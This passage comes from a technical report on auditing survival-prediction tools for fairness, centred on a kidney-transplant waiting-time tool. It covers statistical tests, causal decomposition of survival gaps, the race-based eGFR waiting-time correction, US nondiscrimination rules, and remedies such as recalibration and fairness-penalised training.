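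Telukunta and colleagues already had the data for a much more sensitive audit, since their simulations drew on 624 donor lists of ten recipients each. With the same group shares, using all the lists would reduce the chance level for independence to about 0.001 for gender and 0.002 for race. These levels would be somewhat higher if the same candidates appear on several lists. Scores of 0.09 and 0.13 would then be clear evidence of a difference.

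### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the large-sample formula. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, describe the general method, which works with any fairness measure. For the gender independence score, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Fit the curves for men and women, compute the divergence in both directions, and average the two.
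2. Shuffle the gender labels among the recipients on each donor's list, keeping each recipient's wait and risk together.
3. Refit the curves and recompute the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 10,000.

The result is the p-value, the probability of a score at least this large if gender made no difference to the predictions on a list. It remains valid when the predictions aren't Weibull, when waits and risks are correlated, and when groups are small, because these conditions affect the shuffled scores in the same way as the real one. Shuffling within lists also accounts for similarities among recipients matched to the same donor. However, if the Weibull curves fit badly, a tiny p-value shows that the groups differ, but the score doesn't reliably measure by how much.

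Averaging the two directions matters mainly when the fitted curves differ a lot, because the two divergences are nearly equal when the curves are close. The auditor should publish both divergences as well as their average.

For separation, DiCiccio and colleagues shuffle labels separately within each outcome. The auditor would shuffle labels among the patients who got a kidney, then among those who didn't. Here the shuffling has to cross lists, because the only transplant recipient on a list has no other recipient there to swap labels with. The same method works for sufficiency, whose chance level has no equally simple formula.

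DiCiccio and colleagues warn that analysts often misuse permutation tests, and that some open-source fairness packages include invalid ones. A permutation test is exact only for the hypothesis that the groups have identical distributions. It therefore suits a KL divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical, but not a claim about averages alone.

Suppose Black and other recipients have the same average predicted wait, but the standard deviation is twice as large among the 25 Black recipients as among the 75 others. Shuffling the group labels mixes the two spreads and underestimates how much the difference in means varies. A test meant to have a 5% error rate would then wrongly report a difference in averages about 15% of the time. Dividing the difference by its standard error, recalculated for each shuffle, brings the error rate back to about 5% in large samples. An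 auditor also needs this correction before saying which group has the longer predicted waits.

### Bootstrap intervals

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so the auditor also needs an interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the score for each. The simplest version gives misleading intervals because the score can't be negative.

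Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this problem in several common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups. In one simulation, they divided 5,000 people into 100 equal groups and made the model 80% accurate for every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% bootstrap interval never included zero in 1,000 repetitions, even after they subtracted the average sampling error from each resampled variance. Resampling adds its own sampling error, and when they subtracted that too, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time.

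They also tested an income classifier on US census data. The uncorrected intervals suggested definite differences by race and age in its true positive rate, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The same reasoning applies to a KL divergence when the true difference is small. The published score includes the chance level once, and each bootstrap score includes it twice. Subtracting it once from the published independence scores leaves about 0.005 for gender and 0.02 for race. To build an interval, the auditor would subtract it twice from each bootstrap score. If the predictions aren't Weibull, the permutation test estimates the chance level better than the formula does.

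The interval is easier to construct for a difference that can be positive or negative, such as women's median predicted wait minus men's. Chance raises this difference as often as it lowers it, so an ordinary bootstrap works reasonably well unless the groups are very small. The bootstrap should resample whole donor lists, because recipients on the same list aren't independent. Ten lists are too few for a reliable interval, but 624 would be plenty.

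### Distances that need no distribution family

The Wasserstein distance compares two groups' predictions directly, without fitting a curve. To calculate it for groups of equal size, the auditor sorts each group's predicted waits from shortest to longest, pairs them by rank, and averages the absolute differences. More generally,

W = ∫ |Q_A(p) - Q_B(p)| dp, from p = 0 to 1

Q_A(p) is the predicted wait, in months, that a share p of group A falls below. On the published list, the distance between recipients aged 50 or under and those over 50 is 18 months for waits and 18 percentage points for risks. A Weibull score for age could not be calculated for the same list.

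The Wasserstein distance also reflects differences in spread. If two groups' predictions follow the earlier Weibull curves with the same 12-month median but shapes of 1 and 2, the distance is 6.7 months. Like the KL divergence, it can't be negative, so it also needs a permutation test.

Quantile gaps show where in the distribution the groups differ and which group waits longer. The auditor could report the gaps at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, each with a bootstrap interval. In the same example, the median gap is zero, but the k = 1 group's 90th percentile is 18 months higher.

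Neither method can detect a difference in shape between two groups' predicted curves when applied to predicted medians. Do and colleagues instead estimate the mutual information between a patient's group and a time drawn at random from that patient's predicted distribution. A neural network learns to give high scores to real pairs of group and time and low scores to pairs with shuffled groups. The estimate is higher when the network separates them better. This estimate requires no assumption about the distribution of the times, but with 100 recipients the network could easily fit noise.

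An outside auditor needs each candidate's whole predicted curve to draw these times. For the kidney tool's original version, the two displayed times are enough to determine the curve, because a log-logistic curve has only two parameters. For example, displayed times of 20 and 60 months give α = 20 and 3^β = 9, so β = 2.

An auditor can also model the ratio of the two groups' densities without choosing a distribution family for either group. *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models* (2010) estimates a divergence this way and compares it with a chi-square distribution to test whether the groups differ. The auditor still has to choose a formula for the ratio, but avoids fitting a separate curve to each small group.

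### When a Weibull fit is reasonable

A Weibull fit makes estimates for small groups slightly more stable. With 25 recipients and predictions that follow a Weibull distribution with k = 1, the standard error of the 90th percentile is about 26% if the auditor estimates the percentile directly from the data and 21% if the auditor uses the fitted curve. A badly fitting curve could easily cancel out that improvement.

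The Weibull family is also fairly flexible. Bauckhage notes that a Weibull distribution with k around 3.5 is close to a normal one, so the family can describe predictions that are roughly symmetric as well as those with a long tail. It can't describe predictions that form two separate clumps. If age causes the clumps, the auditor could compare men and women within age bands, provided each band has enough people.

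A Weibull-based score is a reasonable first screen if the log plot is close to straight in every group and few predicted risks are close to 100%. The auditor should calculate the score's p-value by shuffling the labels and report the gap in months alongside the score. If the score and the Wasserstein distance are largest for different comparisons, the auditor should first check how much the predictions vary within each group, because the KL divergence depends on this variation as well as on the gap.

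## Deciding whether a measured difference is unfair

A permutation test can show that two groups' predictions really differ, but not whether the difference is unfair. Telukunta and colleagues mention several possible causes in kidney transplantation, some of them biological. Black patients have more varied tissue types, and only 0.7% of them receive a fully matched transplant, compared with 8.1% of White patients. Pregnancy can leave women with antibodies against many donors. Other causes come from how doctors assess patients. Among people on dialysis who aren't frail, doctors label women frail more often than men, which lowers women's chances of joining the waiting list. A model can also create a difference, for instance by fitting a small group badly.

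Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, list five ways in which groups' data can differ: the patients' features, the event times, the censoring rates, how strongly the features relate to event times, and how strongly they relate to censoring. An auditor can use the list to locate a difference but not to decide whether it is unfair, because higher mortality would appear as earlier deaths whether it was caused by biology or by worse care.

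### Remove the gap, keep it, or keep part of it

Suppose candidates in group A wait 16 months for an offer and candidates in group B wait 24. Of the 8-month gap, 5 months come from antibodies that rule out donors, and 3 come from a rule that credits group B with too little waiting time.

One position is that a tool should predict the same wait for both groups, say 20 months. Supporters can point out that medical records reflect past discrimination, that nobody can reliably separate the fair part of a gap from the unfair part, and that repeating the gap in a prediction may help perpetuate it. This position is most persuasive when group membership has no plausible medical connection to the outcome and least persuasive for age. Pham and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to ask for similar predicted survival times for young and elderly people. In the example, equal predictions would lead a surgeon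 to expect a group B patient's next offer four months too early, and the surgeon might refuse a kidney the patient needed.

Another position is to keep the gap as long as the predictions are calibrated in each group. The surgeon then sees the actual waits, 16 and 24 months. A candidate facing an unjustly long wait needs an accurate estimate at least as much as anyone else. But calibration compares predictions with outcomes under the existing rules, so the tool would still pass if discrimination caused all 8 months of the gap.

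A third option is to keep only the part of the gap that has acceptable causes, so the tool would predict 16 and 21 months. Pham and colleagues describe fairness in similar terms, as a model's ability to work on data without unfair causal pathways. Unlike the other two options, this one can treat antibodies differently from a bad crediting rule. But it requires a causal model and some agreement about which causes are acceptable. The surgeon would also see a prediction of 21 months for a candidate in group B who will still wait 24 months until the unfair causes are removed.

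Judging the forecast and the allocation rule separately reduces the disagreement. The forecast should stay at 24 months while the crediting rule is in force. Once someone corrects the rule, the accurate forecast will fall to 21 months.

### Age in kidney allocation

Age produced by far the largest divergence scores in the kidney audit, but Telukunta and colleagues consider the difference clinically justified. They say that age strongly predicts both death on the waiting list and outcomes after a transplant, and that organ allocation already relies on age-based risk. They add that separating patients by age-based risk is justified as long as it maximises the use of organs.

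These reasons work well for the hazard of death. Older candidates are more likely to die on the waiting list, and a tool that did not show this would endanger them.

Age differences in predicted waiting time are harder to justify than age differences in predicted survival. Older candidates wait longer for good kidneys at least partly because the allocation rules use a survival score that depends on age. Citing the rules to justify the gap is circular if the question is whether the rules should favour younger people. There are independent arguments that they should, because a young recipient may gain more years from a kidney and the "fair innings" principle gives priority to people who have had less life so far. But these are ethical arguments, and evidence that age predicts death doesn't settle them.

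The tool's risk figure depends on both the hazard of death and the length of the wait, because it covers each candidate's own predicted wait. On the published list, a 43-year-old woman has a predicted wait of 6 months and a 2% risk of dying before the next offer, while a 72-year-old woman has a predicted wait of 21 months and an 18% risk. If the older woman's hazard of death were constant, her risk over six months would be 5.5%. By this calculation, her higher hazard explains 3.5 points of the 16-point gap and her longer wait explains 12.5. With a Weibull hazard and shape k = 1.5, her six-month risk would be 3%, and the longer wait would explain 15 points.

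The split also depends on the order of the calculation. If we start with the younger woman and extend her wait to 21 months at a constant hazard, her risk rises from 2% to 6.8%. The wait then explains about 5 points of the gap and the hazard about 11. In either order, a medical justification for the difference in hazard covers only part of the gap. Comparing risks over a common period, as suggested earlier, avoids this ambiguity.

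### The public survey

Telukunta and colleagues also studied how fair the public thinks the tool is. In December 2023, they recruited 85 people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and kept the 83 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw ten lists of potential recipients, with the tool's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. They rated the tool's fairness by age, gender and race on a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair).

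The paper reports the output of a model rather than the average ratings. The model assumes that participants intuitively calculate the three divergence scores for each list, weight them and turn the total into a rating. The algorithm searches for the weights that best reproduce the actual ratings.

| | Weight on independence | Weight on separation | Weight on sufficiency | Modelled rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
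| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 7 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public finds the tool completely fair by gender and race but completely unfair by age. They advise UNOS to explain to the public why the age difference is clinically justified.

The modelled ratings are weak evidence for this conclusion. According to the paper, participants rescale the three scores for each list before weighting them:

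rescaled score = (largest score - this score) / (largest score - smallest score)

The rescaling uses the largest and smallest divergences across the three criteria, so the criterion with the largest divergence always gets 0 and the one with the smallest always gets 1. Multiplying all three divergences by 100 would not change the rescaled values. The rescaling therefore discards the absolute size of the divergences, which is the main difference between the age comparison and the other two.

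Applying this formula to the published scores gives weighted totals of 0.61 for gender, 0.49 for race and 0.40 for age. The paper treats totals near 0 as fair, so age would be the fairest. But the formula seems to be reversed, because it converts the smallest divergence to 1, which counts as unfair in the paper. Correcting this gives 0.39 for gender, 0.51 for race and 0.60 for age. Age is then the least fair, but these totals correspond to ratings of roughly 5, 4 and 3.

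Without rescaling, the totals are 0.12, 0.13 and 2.90. The model gives a rating of 7 to totals below 1/7 (about 0.14) and a rating of 1 to totals above 6/7 (about 0.86), so these totals match the published ratings. The paper's formula for updating the weights also uses unscaled scores. This is only a rough check, because the model calculates scores separately for each list and the published scores seem to cover all 100 recipients. But if the ratings come from unscaled scores, the result for age is almost no evidence of public opinion. All three age scores are above 0.86, so any set of weights would have produced a rating of 1, whatever the participants answered.

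The weights are also hard to interpret. Equal weights would be 0.33 each, and several of the estimates are close to that. Independence and separation differ by only 0.02 for gender, as do separation and sufficiency for race. The paper gives no intervals around the weights. In simulations, the algorithm recovered a weight of about 0.95 when every simulated participant cared only about independence. When the participants were split evenly among the three criteria, the criterion it weighted most heavily changed from run to run. Only the low weight on independence for race clearly differs from equal weights, and that estimate would also need an interval.

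The sample is also a problem for conclusions about age. Only 6% of participants were over 60, compared with 22% in the census figures the paper cites, and 65% were 40 or younger. The paper's description of the estimation mentions 75 participants and doesn't explain what happened to the other eight.

Even a representative survey of this kind wouldn't show which causes of a gap people accept. Participants were told that the tool used age and clinical characteristics, but not why older candidates wait longer. A more useful survey would show participants the same gap with different explanations, such as antibodies, an allocation rule or late referral, and compare their ratings.

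### Splitting a survival gap by cause

People may agree on which causes of a gap are acceptable without knowing how much of the gap each one produces. Plečko estimates how much each cause contributes to the gap in deaths between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients among the Australian intensive care patients from the readmission analysis.

The method sorts the causes of a gap into three pathways:

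- Direct: patients from the two groups have different survival chances even with the same background and the same clinical condition.
- Indirect: one group arrives in a worse clinical condition, measured by diagnosis, a predicted risk of death, and whether the admission was planned.
- Confounded: the groups differ in background, measured by age, sex and the socioeconomic status of their postcode.

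Let z stand for a patient's background and w for their clinical condition. The method calculates survival in imaginary populations that combine features of both groups:

S(a, b, c) = Σ P(T > t | a, z, w) · P(w | b, z) · P(z | c)

The sum covers every combination of z and w. Here c is the group that supplies the mix of backgrounds, b is the group that supplies the clinical conditions for each background, and a is the group whose survival chances apply to patients with those characteristics. With N for non-Indigenous and I for Indigenous patients, the total gap is S(N,N,N) - S(I,I,I). Changing one letter at a time splits it into three parts:

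- direct: S(N,I,I) - S(I,I,I)
- indirect: S(N,N,I) - S(N,I,I)
- confounded: S(N,N,N) - S(N,N,I)

In an invented example, 91% of Indigenous patients are alive after six months. If they had non-Indigenous patients' survival chances for the same characteristics, 90% would be alive. If they also had non-Indigenous patients' clinical conditions, 93% would be. Changing their backgrounds as well gives the actual non-Indigenous figure, 91%. The total gap is zero, but it consists of a direct part of -1 percentage point, an indirect part of +3 and a confounded part of -2.

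The real data had a similar pattern. Non-Indigenous patients had a growing survival advantage for the first three weeks after admission. The gap then shrank, and by day 180 the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients, though the 95% intervals included zero after day 80. The indirect part of the gap reached almost 3 percentage points against Indigenous patients after day 50 and kept growing, which is large when fewer than 10% of all patients died. Plečko attributes this part to more chronic and acute illness among Indigenous patients. The confounded and direct parts both favoured Indigenous patients. The confounded part grew throughout, probably because Indigenous patients were younger on admission, while the direct part levelled off around day 50.

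An auditor who compared only six-month survival would have found no clear difference and might have stopped there. The decomposition suggests that Indigenous patients arrived in intensive care younger and sicker, which is a reason to examine the care they received beforehand.

A Weibull model with the same shape parameter for both groups and no other inputs could not have reproduced the total gap. It assumes a constant hazard ratio, and while more than 90% of patients are alive, this makes the survival gap grow with every further death, so the fitted gap could not have shrunk after three weeks. Plečko avoids this problem by using flexible machine learning models and repeating the decomposition at each time point.

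The results depend on assumptions that the data can't fully test. The method requires non-informative censoring and no unmeasured common causes of group and clinical condition, or of any measured characteristic and survival. Plečko names two possible violations of the requirement about common causes. Genetic variation could be related to both Indigenous status and disease, and living in a remote area, which is more common among Indigenous people, could affect clinical condition and survival.

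A direct effect includes everything that the measured characteristics miss, so it doesn't necessarily show that intensive care staff discriminated against Indigenous patients or favoured them. It could also arise if the risk score overstated how ill those patients were. The confounded part of the difference isn't automatically acceptable, either. Plečko treats socioeconomic status as part of a patient's background because it and Indigenous status share historical causes. If those causes include dispossession or discrimination, many people would consider the resulting deaths unjust.

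An auditor can apply the same decomposition to a tool's predictions. The direct effect of race on a model's predictions is zero by construction if race isn't an input and the auditor includes all the inputs among the background and clinical characteristics. Any racial gap in the kidney tool's predictions would have to arise through inputs such as time on dialysis, antibodies or position on the list, and the auditor would have to judge each of these separately.

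### Biased outcomes and decisions

Separation, sufficiency and calibration all treat a recorded outcome or decision as correct. The kidney audit uses the surgeon's decision, which Telukunta and colleagues don't test for bias. If surgeons refused kidneys too readily for one group, a tool that accurately predicted their decisions could still score well.

Evidence of unequal access to transplantation is stronger for earlier steps than for these decisions. The meta-analysis *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* found that Black patients' odds of joining a waiting list were 0.80 times those of White patients. The odds ratio was 0.40 for a transplant from a living donor and 0.77 for one from a deceased donor, but the 95% interval for deceased donors ran from 0.51 to 1.16, so there may be no difference there. An audit of offers excludes patients who never reach the list, so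 fair offers would not show that access to transplantation is equal.

Recorded waiting time can also be biased. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start to accumulate waiting time before dialysis, once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). For years, many laboratories used formulas that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results. Suppose such a formula raises a Black patient's estimate by 16% and her kidney function falls by 2 units a year. When her race-free estimate is 20, the formula gives 23, so she starts to accumulate waiting time about 17 months later.

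A calibration check can't detect this error. If she receives an offer 40 months after her recorded start, the data show a wait of 40 months instead of 57, and a tool that predicted 40 months would seem accurate. An audit comparing her with a White candidate who waited 40 months would find no gap.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, banned race-based estimates for new listings from July 2022. The ban didn't help people already on the list, so OPTN's board approved a correction on 5 December 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2023 (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). Eligible Black candidates receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*).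 The correction removes the part of the gap that has an unacceptable cause, and because it is made in the allocation system, it can change when patients receive offers.

In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the results in 181,314 candidates. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 candidates had received corrections by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The mean gain was therefore 2.4 years, higher than the median because some candidates gained far more. ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the maximum gain as 21.2 years.

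The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*. The study compared rates before and after the change, so other developments could have contributed to the increase. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports a commentator's view that the increase did not reduce transplants for other groups and that getting onto the list remains the harder problem.

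Missing records limited the correction at one transplant centre. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients there were eligible, but only 109 had received extra waiting time by April 2024. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. People whose earlier care was poorly documented may therefore be the least likely to benefit.

Telukunta and colleagues' audit uses donors from 2021 and 2022, before the correction took effect, so some Black candidates were probably ranked on those lists with too little credited waiting time. A low race score for that period would show that the predictions were similar, but not that waiting time had been credited fairly.

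### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care and creates an ongoing duty to identify risks (text reproduced in AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), healthcare organisations must make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics, and then to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool.

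The kidney tool's mortality model uses age as an input, so a transplant hospital covered by the rule would have to consider it. The rule doesn't ban such inputs or name a fairness criterion, and HHS, the federal health department, has confirmed in a letter that the rule doesn't prescribe how to identify the risks. A hospital could therefore reasonably begin by checking calibration within age groups. The duty to search for risky inputs may not cover a tool that uses only indirect indicators of race or age, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

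The regulation was still in force in June 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the wider 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

In July, HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, an older civil rights law covering race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, which is the kind of difference a fairness audit usually finds. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately. The change amends a different set of regulations and doesn't cover age, but it may make federal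 action less likely when a tool's effects unintentionally differ by race.

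## Correcting a model that fails the comparison

If an audit finds a difference between groups that is unfair or wrong, the right remedy depends on its cause. A badly fitting curve, an underestimated risk and a missing predictor can all produce similar differences.

| What the audit found | First remedy to try | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| One group's predictions are too high at some times and too low at others | A separate shape for that group, or a more flexible curve | The distributional form |
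| One group's risk is too high or too low throughout | Recalibration by group | The predictions |
| The model barely distinguishes patients within a group | Better predictors, or training on more suitable patients | The data |
| A gap remains after these changes | A fairness penalty or worst-group training | The training objective |

The first two remedies are the cheapest, since they usually need no new data.

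### A freer shape and recalibration by group

In the earlier example of two groups with the same median wait, a shared Weibull shape made the wrong group look worse off. Giving each group its own shape, k, adds one parameter and removes the error. If the log plots are curved, the developers need a different distribution family or a spline.

Recalibration adjusts the model's output without changing the model itself. For each group, the auditor adds up the cumulative hazard that the model predicted for each patient up to the end of their record, which gives the expected number of events. The auditor then multiplies the group's predicted hazard by the ratio of observed to expected events. If 320 deaths were expected among older candidates and 400 died, the multiplier is 1.25, and a predicted survival of 60% becomes 0.60^1.25, or 53%.

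A single multiplier can't correct the shape of a curve. Suppose again that a tool predicts group A's curve (k = 1) for group B, whose true k is 2. With complete follow-up, the multiplier for group B is 1.36.

| Group B | Original prediction | After one multiplier | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer within 3 months | 15.9% | 20.9% | 4.2% |
| Offer within 12 months | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| Still waiting at 24 months | 25% | 15% | 6% |

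The total number of events is now right, but the predictions at 3 and 12 months are worse than before. The auditor can avoid this by also correcting the shape:

H_new(t) = (H(t)/c)^b

Here H is the predicted cumulative hazard. The auditor fits a Weibull distribution to the cumulative hazards at the patients' recorded times to estimate its shape b and scale c. If the original curve is a Weibull with shape k, the corrected one is also a Weibull, with shape b·k. In the example, b is 2 and the correction recovers group B's true curve exactly.

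The kidney tool displays times instead of hazards, so the equivalent correction multiplies the times. If half of older candidates have received an offer only after 1.3 times their predicted median, the displayed median should be multiplied by 1.3. The time by which 90% have an offer needs a separate check, because the spread of the log-logistic curve may also be wrong.

Recalibration is unreliable for small groups. The relative standard error of the multiplier is about one divided by the square root of the number of events, so it is 5% with 400 events and 20% with 25. A multiplier of 1.25 based on 25 events could easily be due to chance.

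Recalibration also can't improve the ranking of patients within a group, and it requires the tool to know each patient's group. Using age this way is uncontroversial, but using race needs more caution because kidney function formulas that included race delayed the start of Black patients' waiting time. A clinical characteristic that explains the difference between groups would be a better input than race.

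### Blending in a second model

*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* proposes another way to adjust a finished model, which doesn't need the patient's group when making a prediction. It averages the original survival curve with one from a simpler model:

S_new(t | x) = α(x)·S_original(t | x) + (1 - α(x))·S_simple(t | x)

The weight α(x) lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the patient's characteristics. The method fits the weights and the simpler model together to keep the new predictions close to the original ones while reducing the gap between the groups' average curves. The suggested simpler model has a constant hazard for each patient, which makes it a Weibull model with k = 1.

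This method suits a model whose predictions should be equal across groups. If they shouldn't be equal, the method makes them less accurate. Suppose a calibrated model predicts 90% three-year survival for younger candidates and 60% for older ones, and the simple model predicts 75% for everyone. An equal blend of the two gives 82.5% and 67.5%, which halves the gap but makes both predictions wrong by 7.5 points.

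### Changing the data

Rebalancing the training data when a group is small adds no information about that group. An earlier study of survival after prostate surgery tried synthetic data with equal numbers of each race, and also tried a separate model for each race. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither approach improved predictions for the groups the model served worst.

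Training the model on patients like those it will be used for is more promising. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* compares a Weibull accelerated failure time model, built for people with type 2 diabetes, with the PREVENT equations. Across sex and racial groups, concordance was 0.80 to 0.83 for the Weibull model and 0.55 to 0.59 for PREVENT. Much of this difference arose because PREVENT's developers had excluded people who already had cardiovascular disease. Among patients without it, concordance was 0.61 to 0.67 for the Weibull model and 0.54 to 0.60 for PREVENT.

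In that fairer comparison, the Weibull model ranked patients better in every group, but its gaps between groups were slightly larger, at 0.065 versus 0.058 by race and 0.006 versus 0.002 by sex. An auditor who chose the model with the smaller gaps would have chosen the one that ranked patients worse in every group.

### Penalties during training

A more expensive option is to retrain the model with a fairness penalty, which means minimising

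prediction loss + γ · penalty

A larger γ gives fairness more weight relative to accuracy. The methods differ mainly in what they penalise.

In 2021, Keya and colleagues proposed penalties for Cox models. One version, as Do, Ranganath and colleagues write it, is

Σ (f̄_g - f̄)², summed over groups g

where f̄_g is the average predicted log hazard in group g, relative to the baseline hazard, and f̄ is the average for everyone. If two equally large groups have averages of 0.5 and -0.5, a typical member of the first has 2.7 times the hazard of a typical member of the second, and the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero when the averages match.

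Hu and Chen object that such penalties depend only on predictions and not on what happened to the patients (*Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). Applied to age, the penalty would push the model towards predicting similar hazards for young and old people. Keya and colleagues also proposed a penalty for treating similar individuals differently. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) develops another penalty of this kind, with one version for Cox models and one for whole survival curves.

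Do and colleagues (2023) instead penalise the mutual information between a patient's group and their predicted event time, which is zero only if the predicted times have the same distribution in every group. For each small batch of patients, training makes two adjustments:

1. It improves the neural network described earlier, which estimates the mutual information by telling real pairs of group and predicted time from shuffled ones.
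2. It changes the survival model to fit the observed data better while making that network's task harder.

Do and colleagues train models with several values of γ and keep the model with the smallest Brier score gap, as long as its overall Brier score is no more than 5% worse than without a penalty. Because the method works with predicted times, it takes the baseline hazard into account. But it is still designed to achieve independence, so it suits only groups that ought to have the same predictions.

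### Training for the worst-off without group labels

Both of the group penalties require the developer to name the groups in advance. This can miss people whose disadvantage comes from a combination of characteristics, such as older women with diabetes. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs no group labels. The developer chooses only α, the smallest share of patients that a group must have to receive protection. Hu and Chen's procedure then repeats three steps:

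1. Calculate each patient's loss L under the current model. A larger loss means a worse prediction.
2. Find the threshold η that minimises C·√(average of max(L - η, 0)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α - 1)² + 1).
3. Adjust the model to reduce this quantity, keeping η fixed.

Patients with losses below η have no influence on the adjustment, and the others count in proportion to how far their loss exceeds η. If η is 1, a patient with a loss of 3 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 1.5. The adjustment minimises an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of patients, which limits how badly the model can serve any such group.

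The method works without modification for a Weibull accelerated failure time model, because each patient's loss depends only on their own record. In a Cox model, the loss also depends on everyone still at risk, so Hu and Chen offer two solutions. One splits the training data in two, compares each patient with those at risk in the other half, and then swaps the halves. The other rewrites the Cox loss so that it separates by patient. This second solution was not in their earlier conference paper, *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022). Hu and Chen report that their models often score better on fairness than models with penalties, but are somewhat less accurate than models trained in the ordinary way.

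DRO can badly distort a Weibull model's calibration. Suppose all patients have the same constant hazard, nobody is censored and there are no disadvantaged groups. With k fixed at 1, ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the hazard correctly in a large sample. Minimising Hu and Chen's quantity with α = 0.2 gives a hazard about a fifth as large, so predicted waits are 4.8 times too long. With α = 0.5, they are 2.4 times too long. This is because patients who happened to wait longest have the largest losses, and DRO lengthens everyone's predicted wait to reduce those losses. Anyone using DRO with a Weibull model should therefore recalibrate it afterwards.

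### Results on the free light chain and Framingham data

Do and colleagues compared these methods on the Minnesota free light chain data, with sex as the group. The table shows average changes over ten runs, relative to a neural-network Cox model without a fairness method.

| | Mutual information penalty | Hazard-ratio penalty | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average predicted survival | -71% | -51% | -51% |
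| Brier score gap | -30% | -15% | -15% |
| Calibration gap | +23% | +104% | +106% |
| Overall calibration error | +29% | +148% | +150% |

The mutual information penalty did best on all four measures, but it still made calibration worse. The gap in average predicted survival was initially only 1.5 percentage points, and it fell to 0.4. Overall calibration error rose from 2.7 points to 3.5. The hazard-ratio penalty raised that error to 6.7 points.

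Do and colleagues suggest that the hazard-based methods did badly because they ignore the baseline hazard. This may be part of the explanation, but DRO doesn't try to equalise hazard ratios, and its results are almost identical to those of the hazard-ratio penalty. Something else the Cox versions had in common, such as how they were fitted, may also have contributed.

Penalising predicted times doesn't reliably protect calibration either. When Do and colleagues applied their penalty to two other neural networks, overall calibration error rose by 147% in one and 137% in the other. A penalty on predicted survival probabilities raised the first network's error by only 4%.

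On the Framingham data, the mutual information penalty reduced the gap in average predicted survival by 4% and the Brier score gap by 1.5%, while the calibration gap grew by 24%. The likely reason is that men's and women's actual outcomes differed more than in the free light chain data, where about 27% of both sexes died during follow-up. In Framingham, 25% of women and 40% of men died. Equal predictions for the two sexes would clearly be wrong in Framingham, so the 5% limit on lost accuracy probably ruled out a strong penalty. The hazard-ratio penalty reduced the Framingham gap by 25% but made the overall Brier score 37% worse.

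### Prostate cancer and medical images

The 2026 prostate cancer study used records of 418,968 US patients who had surgery. Do, Ranganath and colleagues compared a neural-network Cox model with two fairer versions. None of the three models used race as an input. One fairer version had the hazard-ratio penalty. The other minimised the largest loss among the racial groups and the full cohort, so it needed group labels during training.

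In the table, concordance is calculated over pairs of patients in which exactly one belongs to the named group, regardless of which died first. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points.

| Group | Concordance: plain | Hazard penalty | Worst-group | Calibration error: plain | Hazard penalty | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
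| White | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 29.9 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |

Both methods improved concordance and calibration for Black patients, but concordance fell slightly for White patients. The hazard penalty made calibration worse for Hispanic and Asian patients, and worst-group training made it worse for Asian patients and slightly worse for White patients.

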